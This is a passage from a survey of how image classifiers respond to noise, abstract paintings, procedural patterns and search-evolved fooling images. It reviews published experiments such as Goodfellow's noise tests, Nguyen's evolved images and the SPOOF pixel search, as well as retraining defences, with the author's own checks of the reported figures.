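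where $y(x)$ is the right label of the photograph. They also counted the photographs that the classifier mislabelled under at least one of the 1,000 patterns. On Inception v3, the median pattern gave an error rate of 57.7%, and the at-least-one rate was 93.6%.

Only the 57.7% figure measures the effect of an undesigned pattern. The 93.6% figure is the result of a search, because it depends on using the classifier's output to select a pattern for each photograph. The formula for repeated tries also overestimates the errors here. A thousand independent tries at 57.7% would have produced an error on practically every photograph, but 6.4% of the photographs kept their right label under every pattern.

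A single computed pattern is the obvious control for a single random one. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) gives an algorithm for computing such a pattern. It goes through a set of photographs, finds the smallest addition that would bring each one to the boundary of another label, and combines these additions into one pattern of limited size. The paper's success rate is the share of photographs whose label changes, but some of those changes may correct a wrong label. A fair comparison would score both patterns against the correct labels.

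Co and colleagues chose a different control, an attack that computes a separate change for each photograph under the same limit of 16. Among photographs that Inception v3 originally classified correctly, this attack succeeded on 73.6% with up to 1,000 queries per photograph, while trying the 1,000 random Perlin patterns succeeded on 91.6%. The computed attack reached 96.9% with up to 10,000 queries, so which of the two looks stronger depends on the query limit.

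It is also hard to make patterns equally strong. Co and colleagues point out that coarse patterns are more visible than fine ones under the same limit on pixel changes. They chose Perlin noise partly because it looks like known crafted patterns, so it may be unusually disruptive for a pattern that wasn't designed to fool a classifier. Testing other patterns would help to settle this, and *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) tests two more from computer graphics, Simplex and Worley noise.

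The overlay design measures only how far a pattern interferes with recognising a cat. A classifier might recognise the cat despite the pattern, yet label the bare pattern "maze" with confidence 0.99. The confident-error rate and the two detection measures are still the right ones for bare patterns, paintings and static.

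## What classifiers say about noise, abstract art and other images not aimed at them

Random noise fooled two neural networks in 2014 more often than a standard attack did, even when counting only mistakes made with confidence above 0.5. There is much less evidence on paintings and other abstract images. For some of the best-known results on simple patterns, researchers tuned the patterns against a classifier, which makes those patterns partly attacks.

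### Gaussian noise on small classifiers

Goodfellow and colleagues made noise images by drawing every pixel value at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They gave 10,000 of these images to classifiers trained on MNIST and 1,000 to one trained on CIFAR-10. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any label a probability above 0.5.

A maxout network trained on MNIST made an error on 98.35% of the noise images, with a mean confidence of 92.8% on its mistakes. A convolutional maxout network trained on CIFAR-10 made an error on 93.4%, with a mean confidence of 84.4%. A single-layer softmax classifier made an error on 59.8%, with a mean confidence of 70.8%.

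Goodfellow and his co-authors also replaced the softmax layer of the MNIST maxout network with ten separate yes-or-no outputs. These probabilities need not add up to 1, so the network could have given every digit a probability near 0. It still gave some digit more than 0.5 on 68% of the noise images, with a mean confidence of 87.9%. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 therefore can't fully explain the confident errors, and on this network it seems to account for less than a third of them.

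An RBF network was the only classifier that made no errors on noise. It gives a label a high score only when the picture lies close to a point learned in training.

The same researchers attacked the same kinds of classifier with the fast gradient sign method, which gives the closest available comparison between undesigned and crafted images. They counted every wrong label on an attacked image as an error, whatever its confidence, so the published rates don't match up directly. But the mean confidence puts limits on the missing figure. If a share $q$ of the mistakes had confidence of 0.5 or less, the mean confidence $m$ over all mistakes can be at most $0.5q + (1-q)$, and so

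$$q \le 2(1-m).$$

On attacked digits, the maxout network had a mean confidence of 97.6% on its mistakes. At most 4.8% of those mistakes can have had confidence of 0.5 or less. Its overall error rate was 89.4%, so its confident-error rate was between 85.1% and 89.4%. The same reasoning gives the other ranges here:

| Classifier | Noise images given a label with confidence above 0.5 | Attacked images given a wrong label with confidence above 0.5 |
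|---|---|---|
| Maxout network, MNIST | 98.35% | 85.1% to 89.4% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 81.2% to 87.2% |
| Single-layer softmax classifier, MNIST | 59.8% | 58.5% to 99.9% |
| RBF network, MNIST | 0% | at most 1.3% |

(The attack made the RBF network mislabel 55.4% of the digits, but with a mean confidence of only 1.2%, so very few of those mistakes can have exceeded 0.5.)

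Noise produced confident errors more often than the attack on both maxout networks. On the single-layer classifier, the attack probably produced them more often, since almost all of the possible range for its error rate lies above the rate for noise. Mean confidence was higher under attack on all three classifiers that noise fooled, so the attack might also produce more confident errors than noise on the maxout networks at a threshold of 0.9. This attack takes a single step of fixed size, whereas others take many.

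The test also favoured the noise because its pixel values were more extreme than those of real images. MNIST pixel values run from 0 to 1, but half of the values drawn from this distribution are negative and another 16% are above 1. The squared pixel values of a typical noise image add up to about as much as those of an all-white image, the maximum for a valid MNIST image. On CIFAR-10, the noise varied about twice as widely as the preprocessed photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues expect classifiers to be most confident on inputs far from the training data, so noise within the normal range might well have fooled them less.

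Training can fix this fault. The team trained a maxout network that made no errors on Gaussian noise and did no worse on ordinary images. But they could still fool it by applying the fast gradient sign method to a noise image, as Gilmer and colleagues' argument about fixed sources of images would predict. There is no published failure rate for the altered noise. A network that has learned to handle one kind of noise might also fail on another kind that nobody searched for.

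### Pollock paintings on an ImageNet network

*Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) tested Inception-v4, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, on 11 abstract paintings by Jackson Pollock, who made pictures by dripping and pouring paint. The network gave 7 of the 11 a label with probability above 0.5. The labels were "coil", "ant", "poncho", "spider web" and "rapeseed".

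Seven out of 11 is 64%, but so small a sample leaves a wide range of possible rates. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better than the usual formula, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} .$$

With $\hat p = 7/11$, $n = 11$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 35% to 85%. This assumes the 11 paintings were a random draw from some larger set. At best that set is Pollock's work, and paintings made of flat coloured rectangles might get quite different answers. "Spider web" is also a less strange answer than "poncho", because a tangle of thin lines does look a bit like a web.

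Noise had much less effect on the same network. Hechtlinger and his co-authors gave it 100 noise images, and "kite" got the highest average probability, 0.084, followed by "envelope" with 0.031. The top five labels together averaged 0.196. That is far more than the 0.005 they would get if all 1,000 labels were equally likely, but the network evidently did not label a typical noise image with confidence.

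An average of 0.084 could include some confident errors, because it could come from 100 images with about 0.084 each or from eight images near 1 and the rest near 0. The published "standard error" of 0.028 for "kite" could fit either case, depending on what the term means. A standard error is usually the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, which would make the standard deviation 0.28. That is about as large as it can be for probabilities with this average, and it would require a few images near 1 and the rest near 0. If 0.028 is instead the standard deviation itself, nearly every image got a low probability for "kite". The second reading seems more likely, since noise images of one kind resemble each other closely and should get similar outputs.

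On one network, paintings with visible structure got confident labels more often than noise did, probably by a wide margin. In the MNIST results, though, noise alone was enough to get confident labels. The networks, the training data and perhaps the scale of the noise differed, and any of these could explain the different results.

Hechtlinger and colleagues also tested Inception-v4 on a famous photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston in the boxing ring. ImageNet has no label for boxing. The network's top choice was "volleyball", with probability 0.38, and its top five labels, all connected with sport, had a combined probability of 0.781. One photograph is weak evidence, but here the network spread its probability over several related labels, whereas for most of the Pollocks it gave more than half to a single label.

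### Noise that nearly always gets the same label

Two noise images differ at almost every pixel, yet a network tends to give them the same label. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, made Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the images in each dataset, so its overall brightness and contrast were normal. They gave 100 noise images to each of four CIFAR-10 networks and 1,000 to each of four ImageNet networks:

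| Network | Training data | Most common labels for noise |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | cat 100% |
| PyramidNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | cat 95%, bird 5% |
| DIA-ResNet-164 | CIFAR-10 | cat 77%, bird 23% |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | bird 100% |
| BN-Inception | ImageNet | chain mail 99.3% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | doormat 98.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | prayer rug 93.6%, chain mail 6.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | window screen 78.8%, jean 13.7% |

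Menn and his co-authors suggest that cats and birds appear in so many shapes and postures in CIFAR-10 that networks learn to use those labels for anything unclear. The labels that ImageNet networks choose most often for these images mostly name things with a simple grid or weave, and the team suspects that networks default to such labels unless something in the picture indicates another. Both suggestions are guesses that the experiment doesn't test. For ImageNet, it may also be that fine random speckle really does look more like a doormat than an ambulance.

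These results include labels but not confidences. A network that labels all noise "doormat" might give that label a probability of 0.99 or 0.05. The Inception-v4 result suggests that low values are possible.

Because a network tends to give noise images the same label, noise is a poor way to make it produce any other label. VGG-16 labelled none of 1,000 noise images "ambulance", so the true rate for that label is probably below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the label would fail to appear in 1,000 independent tries only 5% of the time. An attacker who wanted that label would therefore expect to need more than 330 noise images, and perhaps far more. The most common label also differs between networks trained on the same data, so an attacker would have to send a network at least one noise image to discover which label it usually produces.

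Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar but weaker skew. Of the noise images that fooled their MNIST maxout network, 45.3% were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7% were labelled "frog" and none were labelled "airplane", "automobile", "horse", "ship" or "truck", so the rest must have been labelled "bird", "cat", "deer" or "dog".

They then showed how much a little search changes this. To get a chosen label $i$, they added to a noise image $x$ a small multiple of the gradient of that label's probability:

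$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\nabla_x\, p(y=i \mid x).$$

One such step produced the label "truck" every time, although plain noise had never produced it. "Airplane" was the hardest label, with a success rate of 24.7% per noise image, so an attacker would need about four images on average. The average success rate across all ten labels was 75.3%. Plain noise had produced a confident label on this kind of network nearly every time, but the attacker could not choose which one.

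### Textures and simulated camera faults

Researchers often use a collection called Textures to test how classifiers handle unfamiliar images. It has 5,640 images of objects that show one of 47 patterns, such as stripes. Many of the images have a correct ImageNet label, which makes the collection a less suitable source of undesigned patterns than it looks. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 randomly chosen images and, leaving aside the unclear cases, found something on ImageNet's list in 25.6%. For example, images filed under "striped" often show a zebra. Other researchers had already published a version without four categories that match ImageNet labels directly (bubbly, honeycombed, cobwebbed and spiralled), but about 20% of its images still showed a listed object.

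A classifier that made no mistakes could thus have an apparent confident-error rate of about 26% on Textures, because it would correctly recognise listed objects such as zebras. The same problem affects ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of photographs of supposedly unlisted things. Bitterwolf and his co-authors found listed objects in 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images they checked. Some ImageNet-O categories also overlap with ImageNet's own, such as pickle and cucumber.

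These mix-ups penalise better networks more. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is not on the list, in front of oranges, which are. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with confidence above the threshold of 0.38, which the usual scoring would count as a mistake. ResNet-50 wrongly labelled the same picture "squirrel monkey", but the scoring would count this as a success because its confidence was below the threshold.

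Bitterwolf and his co-authors responded by building NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 categories. They checked each photograph for listed objects. They also made synthetic images that look nothing like photographs, which they call "unit tests" after the small checks that programmers run on separate parts of a program. Some of these images imitate what a classifier might receive from a broken camera.

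They used the images to test detectors, which are rules for flagging unfamiliar pictures. The simplest detector flags any picture on which the classifier's confidence is low. Surprisingly many detectors had trouble with the synthetic images, which were supposed to be easy, and methods that did well on natural photographs had the most trouble. Good results on photographs of unlisted animals or food therefore don't guarantee good results on static or stripes. A detector's failure doesn't always mean the classifier was confident, because many detectors use something other than its confidence.

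Newer test sets for ImageNet classifiers may not add much evidence about abstract images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes three such sets, NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. The last is a hand-checked collection of 31,807 images from 637 categories. All three consist of pictures from named categories, which people can generally recognise. A network could handle them perfectly and still label Pollock paintings as spider webs. The networks in the noise and painting experiments all date from 2022 or earlier, so their error rates may not carry over to current classifiers.

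Some indirect evidence suggests that texture alone can produce confident mistakes. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues kept because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Hoak and colleagues identified the textures in these photographs and compared them with the textures typical of each photograph's true label and of the label the classifier gave. The textures matched the wrong label closely and the true label poorly. If a misleading texture can outweigh a visible object such as a dragonfly, a texture with no object in it should also be able to get a confident label, although these photographs do not test that directly.

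### Patterns laid over labelled photographs

The main difficulty with patterns laid over photographs is deciding which count as undesigned, because researchers have often picked a pattern after seeing how classifiers respond to it.

Menn and colleagues compared the effects of random and computed patterns on 200 ImageNet photographs. They raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing the direction at random. Four networks labelled 81.8% of the photographs correctly on average, both with and without this noise. When a computation chose the directions instead, accuracy fell to 13.2%, although every pixel value still changed by 0.02.

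That computation involved a lot of search. For each photograph, Menn and his co-authors made ten slightly noisy copies and ran an iterative attack on each copy against 270 networks, none of which were among the four in the test. They averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations and kept only the sign of the average at each pixel. Perturbations computed against a single ResNet-50 were weaker on the other three networks, which still got 63.3% right, but they reduced that ResNet-50's own accuracy to zero.

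Patterns with some structure do far better than random noise without any computation against a classifier. Besides the Perlin noise already described, Co and colleagues tested Gabor noise, which adds up many small striped patches at random positions. They used the same 5,000 photographs and the same limit of 16 on colour changes. The error rates for Inception v3 were:

| Pattern | Number of patterns | Lowest error rate | Median | Highest |
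|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 10,000 | 26.0% | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| Gabor noise | 1,000 | 24.7% | 49.1% | 61.8% |
| Perlin noise | 1,000 | 26.4% | 57.7% | 73.2% |

Not counting the photographs that Inception v3 gets wrong anyway, a typical Gabor pattern raised the error rate by about 27 percentage points and a typical Perlin pattern by about 35. Random noise raised it by less than 5, even though it changed every colour value by 16, the maximum allowed. The structured patterns therefore caused more errors because of how their changes were arranged, not their size.

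The medians involve no tuning against Inception v3, although the researchers chose the two families of pattern and added a step that turns the Perlin noise into distinct bands. The highest values are the best of a thousand draws, so they are already the result of a small search.

Co and his co-authors also tuned the patterns with an optimiser that used earlier results to choose the next settings. The best Perlin pattern they found by tuning on 500 separate photographs gave an error rate of 72.9% on the original 5,000, about the same as the best of the thousand random draws. Only four settings control a Perlin pattern, so further tuning seems unlikely to raise the error rate much.

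Tuning the Perlin patterns saves queries. With a limit of 100 queries per photograph, an optimiser working on one photograph at a time fooled Inception v3 on 91.6% of those the network had labelled correctly. Successful attempts took 7 queries on average, whereas random Perlin patterns would need about 36. The computed attack fooled the network on only 36.7% within the same limit. It can adjust pixels much more freely, which makes stronger attacks possible but means the search takes longer.

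The classifier can mislabel these photographs with low confidence. In the published example, it labelled a photograph "tabby" with a probability of 0.706. When a procedural pattern was laid over the photograph, it chose "shower curtain" with a probability of only 0.236, and "tabby" came second with 0.157. This mistake raises the ordinary error rate but not the confident-error rate, which uses a threshold of 0.5.

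Most patterns did not push photographs towards one label. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label applied to at most 10% of the photographs. The clearest exception was the strongest Gabor pattern, where 37.8% of the mislabelled photographs were labelled "window screen". The labels for bare noise are much more predictable, presumably because there is no underlying photograph to influence them.

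Training on perturbations computed from gradients partly protected a classifier against Perlin noise. Co and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Inception-ResNet-v2 with one trained this way. Both mislabelled 20.1% of unaltered photographs. Adding one strong Perlin pattern raised the error rate to 58.2% for the ordinary version and 45.9% for the one trained on perturbations.

An even simpler kind of pattern is a wave with a single frequency, called a Fourier pattern, which looks like regular stripes or a fine check. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added such waves to ImageNet photographs and measured the share whose label changed. These figures are for changes of at most 10 out of 255:

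| Pattern | How it was chosen | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | At random | 8.2% | 8.5% | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| Fourier pattern | Best frequency on average for the four networks | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
| Fourier pattern, keeping only the signs | Same frequency | 44.1% | 40.1% | 53.3% | 39.5% |
| Crafted universal perturbation | Best ready-made pattern for each network | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

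The Fourier patterns come surprisingly close to the crafted ones, but they too were chosen to fool the networks in the table. Tsuzuku and Sato tried the different frequencies on batches of photographs and kept the one that changed the most labels. This search was much simpler than the one behind a crafted perturbation, since it used only the networks' labels and had to find just two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequency.

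The crafted perturbations were at a disadvantage because Tsuzuku and Sato took them from earlier work instead of computing new ones, and had added extra layers to their own versions of GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They mention that perturbations of this kind changed over 80% of labels in the earlier experiments, so the gap between a tuned wave and a newly crafted pattern is probably wider than the table shows.

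A wave picked at random would presumably have much less effect than the tuned one. The ImageNet networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies but fairly robust to high ones. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, 2023) found that which frequencies a network is sensitive to depends on its training data, training method and design. A regular pattern, such as a fence or a window blind, might disturb one classifier badly but not another.

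### Abstract images and attacks on the same classifier

No published experiment seems to compare a classifier's confidence on abstract art with its confidence on crafted images. Hechtlinger and colleagues had both kinds of image, but they tested the paintings on Inception-v4 and attacked 200 photographs on ResNet-50. For the attacked photographs, they report how well their own method for declining to answer worked, but not how confident ResNet-50 was. A comparison would also need a larger sample of paintings. If the true share of Pollocks with a confident label is 64%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take about 360 paintings.

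Partial comparisons suggest that whether noise or a computed attack works better depends on what the attacker needs. If any confident label will do, plain noise can match or beat a simple attack, at least on the maxout networks of 2014. If the attacker needs a particular label, a single gradient step produced one that a thousand noise images had failed to produce. If the image must remain a recognisable photograph, random noise was nearly useless at sizes where computed changes were very effective, and untuned Perlin and Gabor patterns fell in between.

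*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* also compares confidence on a single network, a ResNet that tells cats from dogs, but it uses noisy photographs instead of abstract images. It compares images crafted by three attacks with a mix of ordinary photographs and photographs with random noise. The measure is entropy, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. With only two labels, lower entropy always means higher confidence.

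For two attacks that take many small steps, classifiers were more confident about a successful crafted image than about a randomly chosen comparison image about 71% and 68% of the time, respectively. For a one-step attack, this happened 51% of the time, no better than chance. A longer search apparently increased confidence as well as producing a wrong label. But the published figures don't separate the noisy photographs from the clean ones, so they don't show how large the difference would be against noisy photographs alone.

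## Unrecognisable images found by searching against a classifier

Searches have produced many fooling images that look like things nobody designed, such as television static, woven cloth or a black square with a few coloured dots. The search kept each image because a classifier gave some label a high probability.

The best-known fooling images come from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. The researchers had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures of the things on the label list, not images that fool the classifier, but most of the images were unrecognisable. A student art exhibition that took about a third of its submissions accepted a selection of the results, which then hung in a university museum.

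### Evolving a picture for every label

The main target was AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in a version that mislabelled 42.6% of test photographs. Nguyen and his co-authors used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one place for each of the 1,000 labels and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a picture at random from the archive.
2. Change it at random.
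3. Submit the new picture to AlexNet and read the probabilities of all 1,000 labels.
4. Wherever the new picture gets a higher probability for a label than the picture now in that label's place, put the new one there instead.

The algorithm uses only the classifier's output, so a black-box attacker who can read confidences could run it.

The results depend heavily on how the pictures are changed at random, and the team tried two methods. The direct encoding stores three numbers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each pixel of a 256 by 256 picture. All of them start as random noise. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing in a step, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The numbers change independently, so the pictures keep looking like static.

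The second version uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position, $(x, y)$, and returns its colour. Its units apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian (a bell curve). A Gaussian of $x$ has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, which makes the picture symmetrical, and a sine of $y$ makes it repeat from top to bottom. The search changes the CPPN's units, connections and weights instead of the pixels, so a single change can alter the whole picture. CPPNs can draw recognisable things. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved such pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first label for these was often related to the name people had given them.

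Nguyen and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which requires the network's weights. They started from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise added and changed it in many small steps towards a target label. Each step was like the single step that Goodfellow and colleagues had applied to noise images.

The method resembles a targeted attack on a photograph, but with no photograph to preserve, it doesn't limit the total change. The search stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%, and the pictures were still mostly unrecognisable. Blurring the picture slightly at each step, or shrinking its pixel values, made the results easier to recognise and usually lowered the confidence a little.

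### How confident AlexNet was, and compared with what

On AlexNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% or more for 45 of them. CPPN pictures reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, was much easier to fool, and both encodings reached a median of 99.99% on it within 200 generations.

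A later replication suggests that static fooled AlexNet less often than regular patterns did because the search for static was too short. Gupta and colleagues re-implemented both searches and got medians on AlexNet similar to the original ones, 90.81% for CPPN pictures and 25.89% for the direct encoding. When they allowed the direct encoding 50,000 queries per label instead of 8,000, its median rose to 99.91%.

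These query counts are averages, and they understate the amount of selection because MAP-Elites tests every picture against every label. At 8,000 queries per label, the picture kept for "ambulance" is the highest-scoring of about 8 million.

The selection also matters for a comparison that Nguyen and colleagues make with real photographs. AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, 86.7% on those it labelled correctly and 33.7% on those it got wrong. The 88.11% for CPPN pictures is about as high as for the photographs it labelled correctly. But every photograph was included, whatever its score, whereas each CPPN picture was the best of roughly 2 million. The comparison therefore shows how high a search can push the confidence, but it is little guide to how AlexNet would classify an unselected pattern of stripes.

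Labels for dogs and cats were the hardest to reach. Nguyen and his co-authors offer two explanations. One is that ImageNet has over a hundred of these labels, and anything that raises the score for one breed tends to raise the scores for similar breeds, so softmax splits the probability among them. The other is that the network was trained on so many pictures of dogs and cats that it learned them better. They did not test either explanation, but the same group of labels was also difficult in a later study that used a different network and search method.

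Some of the images transfer to networks that played no role in the search. Nguyen and colleagues trained a second AlexNet from different random starting weights, evolved pictures against each network, and tested them on the other. The two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the pictures, but agreed with confidence above 99% on only 6.1%. Agreement was lower between networks of different design. AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave the same label to 20.7% of the pictures evolved against GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Labels chosen at random would match for about 0.1%. So the pictures contain some features that separately trained networks respond to in the same way, but also many that work only on the network used in the search.

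Requiring an image to fool several networks at once did not prevent fooling either. The team ran the search against the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, it had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 labels, and the median across all labels was 65.2%.

### One colour and a handful of pixels

CPPN pictures often contain hints of their label, such as the red stitching on white in one that AlexNet labelled "baseball". Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) wanted images without such hints, so in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?* they altered a few pixels on a single-colour canvas. They call the results sparse fooling images.

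For a simple enough classifier, they could work out exactly when such an image exists. Take two labels, a single weighted sum per label with no constant, and pixel values from 0 to $R$. Let $\delta_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the target label minus its weight for the other label. On a black canvas, only the altered pixels contribute to the scores, so the best choice is to set the $k$ pixels with the largest positive $\delta_i$ to full brightness. Some image with $k$ altered pixels reaches confidence $M$ exactly when

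$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \;\le\; R \sum_{i \in I_k} \delta_i ,$$

where $I_k$ is that set of pixels. For a confidence of 99% the left side is about 4.6. With pixel values from 0 to 1, five pixels are enough if their weight differences average 0.92. Kumano and his co-authors derive similar conditions for two non-linear models and conclude that more complex models are more vulnerable. That conclusion seems shaky to me, since the growth rates behind it assume that all the relevant weights are positive.

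Finding such images for deep networks required a search, which used differential evolution. This method keeps 500 candidates, each a list of the positions and colours of the altered pixels. It makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if the network gives it higher confidence for the target label. Running 3,000 rounds takes about 1.5 million queries per image.

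On VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, altering five pixels (about 0.5% of the image) on a black canvas produced an average confidence of about 99% for each of the ten labels. Results depended heavily on the canvas colour. On blue, the search never got above 0% confidence for "automobile", even with 125 pixels. A second method, which uses the network's weights and may alter more pixels, produced blue images with that label, so the first failure came at least partly from a weak search.

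The method mostly failed on ImageNet. Kumano and colleagues tried five pixels for each label on ResNet-50, with a shorter search of about 250,000 queries per image, and nearly all the confidences stayed low. Five pixels are only 0.01% of a 224-by-224 picture. A far longer search, about 30 million queries, found one grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled "centipede" with 91% confidence. (Gupta and colleagues write that the method failed to fool ImageNet classifiers at all, which overlooks the centipede.)

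Kumano and colleagues also compared four small networks on MNIST. The most vulnerable used max pooling, a step that keeps only the largest response in each small area and discards its exact position. The search fooled this network with confidence near 100% for almost every digit and canvas colour. A similar network without max pooling resisted most of the grey and white canvases but none of the black ones. A third design, CapsNet, never had more than 21% confidence on a sparse image, and the paper classes it as robust. But its average confidence on real digits was 20%, so it may have been as confident on the sparse images as on real digits.

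### SPOOF

Gupta and colleagues' preprint describes a much simpler search that works on ImageNet. SPOOF starts from a black image $x$. At each step it picks a random pixel and one of its three colour channels, sets that value to a random number between 0 and 1, and submits the changed image $x'$ to the classifier. It keeps the change if the probability of the target label $\ell$ has gone up:

$$x \leftarrow x' \quad \text{if} \quad p(\ell \mid x') > p(\ell \mid x).$$

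Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. There is no population, no gradient and no limit on the number of altered pixels. The results below are for 50,000 queries per label, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels as targets:

| Classifier | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Labels counted as fooled | Pixels changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.85% | 75.42% | 89.12% | 2.35% |
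| ResNet-50 | 98.02% | 79.53% | 96.04% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 99.61% | 99.41% | 100% | 3.62% |

The final images are black with roughly 600 to 1,800 scattered coloured pixels. In 50,000 random picks, the search tries changing only about 28% of each image's 150,528 colour values.

For AlexNet and ResNet-50, the means are far below the medians, so the search did not reach high confidence for some labels. On AlexNet, if the easier half of the labels had confidences between 96.85% and 100%, the harder half must have averaged between 51% and 54%. On the transformer, the search reached high confidence for almost every label, with a median of 95% after only 13,700 queries. Gupta and colleagues call the transformer arguably the current state of the art, but its design dates from 2020.

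With the same 50,000 queries per label, the direct encoding did slightly better than SPOOF on AlexNet (99.91%). On ResNet-50, SPOOF did clearly better than either older method, which reached medians of 79.51% and 81.82%. SPOOF also worked from a white canvas, though a little more slowly. It did worst when it started from random noise, especially against ResNet-50.

The column of labels counted as fooled shows Gupta and colleagues' success rate, for which they give no confidence threshold. On AlexNet, the short version of the direct encoding had a success rate of 65.40% and a median confidence of 25.89%. Half of the labels ended at or below that median, so at least 15.4% of all labels counted as successes with confidence no higher than 25.89%. Success probably means only that the target label ranked first, which, with 1,000 labels, can happen at a probability of a few per cent if the others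 are lower still. The figure is therefore a targeted success rate rather than a measure of confident errors, and 65% success doesn't mean that the search found images with 99% confidence for 65% of the labels.

Apart from the re-run of Nguyen's experiments, there has been little replication. No independent group seems to have repeated SPOOF on images yet. Two of SPOOF's three authors have since applied the same kind of search to strings of symbols.

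### Retraining on the images that worked

An obvious defence is to add the fooling images to the training set under a new label and retrain the classifier. All three teams tried this, and their results appear to contradict each other.

Nguyen and colleagues began with MNIST. They added 6,000 CPPN pictures to the training set as an eleventh class, trained a new network, evolved pictures against it, and added 1,000 of those. They kept retraining, evolving and adding pictures in this way through 15 networks. Error rates on real digits stayed at about 0.9%. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved pictures fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it always recovered, and it was 99.15% for the fifteenth.

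On ImageNet, one round of retraining made AlexNet harder to fool. They added 9,000 CPPN pictures as a new class, about seven times as many as there are photographs in an ordinary class, and trained the network again. The same search then reached a median confidence of 11.7%, down from 88.1%, and the error rate on ordinary photographs was unchanged. They say retraining did not prevent fooling without the extra-large class.

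The retrained network had apparently learned to spot the style of CPPN pictures. It put 45 of 70 Picbreeder images into the new class, although people can recognise what those images show. Nguyen and his co-authors suspect that this style is easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which would explain why the defence failed on MNIST. They tested the retrained network only against more CPPN pictures, so static or scattered dots might still have fooled it.

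Kumano and colleagues found that networks retrained on CIFAR-10 to recognise fooling images could still be fooled by new searches. Each round, they made 6,000 sparse images on black canvases and retrained VGG16 with most of them in an eleventh class. The retrained networks recognised every sparse image held back from training. New searches succeeded 99% of the time against the original network, then 62%, 89%, 35% and 19% after successive rounds. Searches for "automobile" still fooled the last network 75% of the time. When the searches used white canvases instead of black ones, the success rate returned to 99%.

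Gupta and colleagues conclude that retraining "offers no meaningful resilience". They added 10,000 fooling images for training as a 1,001st class and repeated each search. The median confidences before and after were:

| Search (queries per label) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN (2,000) | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct encoding (50,000) | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
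| SPOOF (50,000 before, 150,000 after) | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

The medians in the SPOOF row don't measure how much retraining helped, because the search after retraining had three times as many queries. SPOOF extended that search because confidence was still rising at 50,000 queries. This suggests that retraining slowed the search somewhat, which SPOOF acknowledges. An attacker with enough queries can still fool the retrained classifier.

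A bigger limitation is that they retrained only the final layer, so the network had to detect the new class using features it had learned for telling photographs apart. If a fooling image produces nearly the same features as a photograph of an airplane, no choice of weights in the last layer will separate the two. Kumano and colleagues saw signs of this in VGG16, where sparse images lay close to photographs of their target class in the second-to-last layer, at least in a two-dimensional summary of the features.

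For AlexNet, with CPPN pictures and searches of about the same length, retraining the whole network lowered the median from 88.1% to 11.7%, while retraining only the last layer lowered it from 90.81% to 83.97%. The experiments differ in other ways, including training time, but the frozen layers are the most likely reason for the gap.

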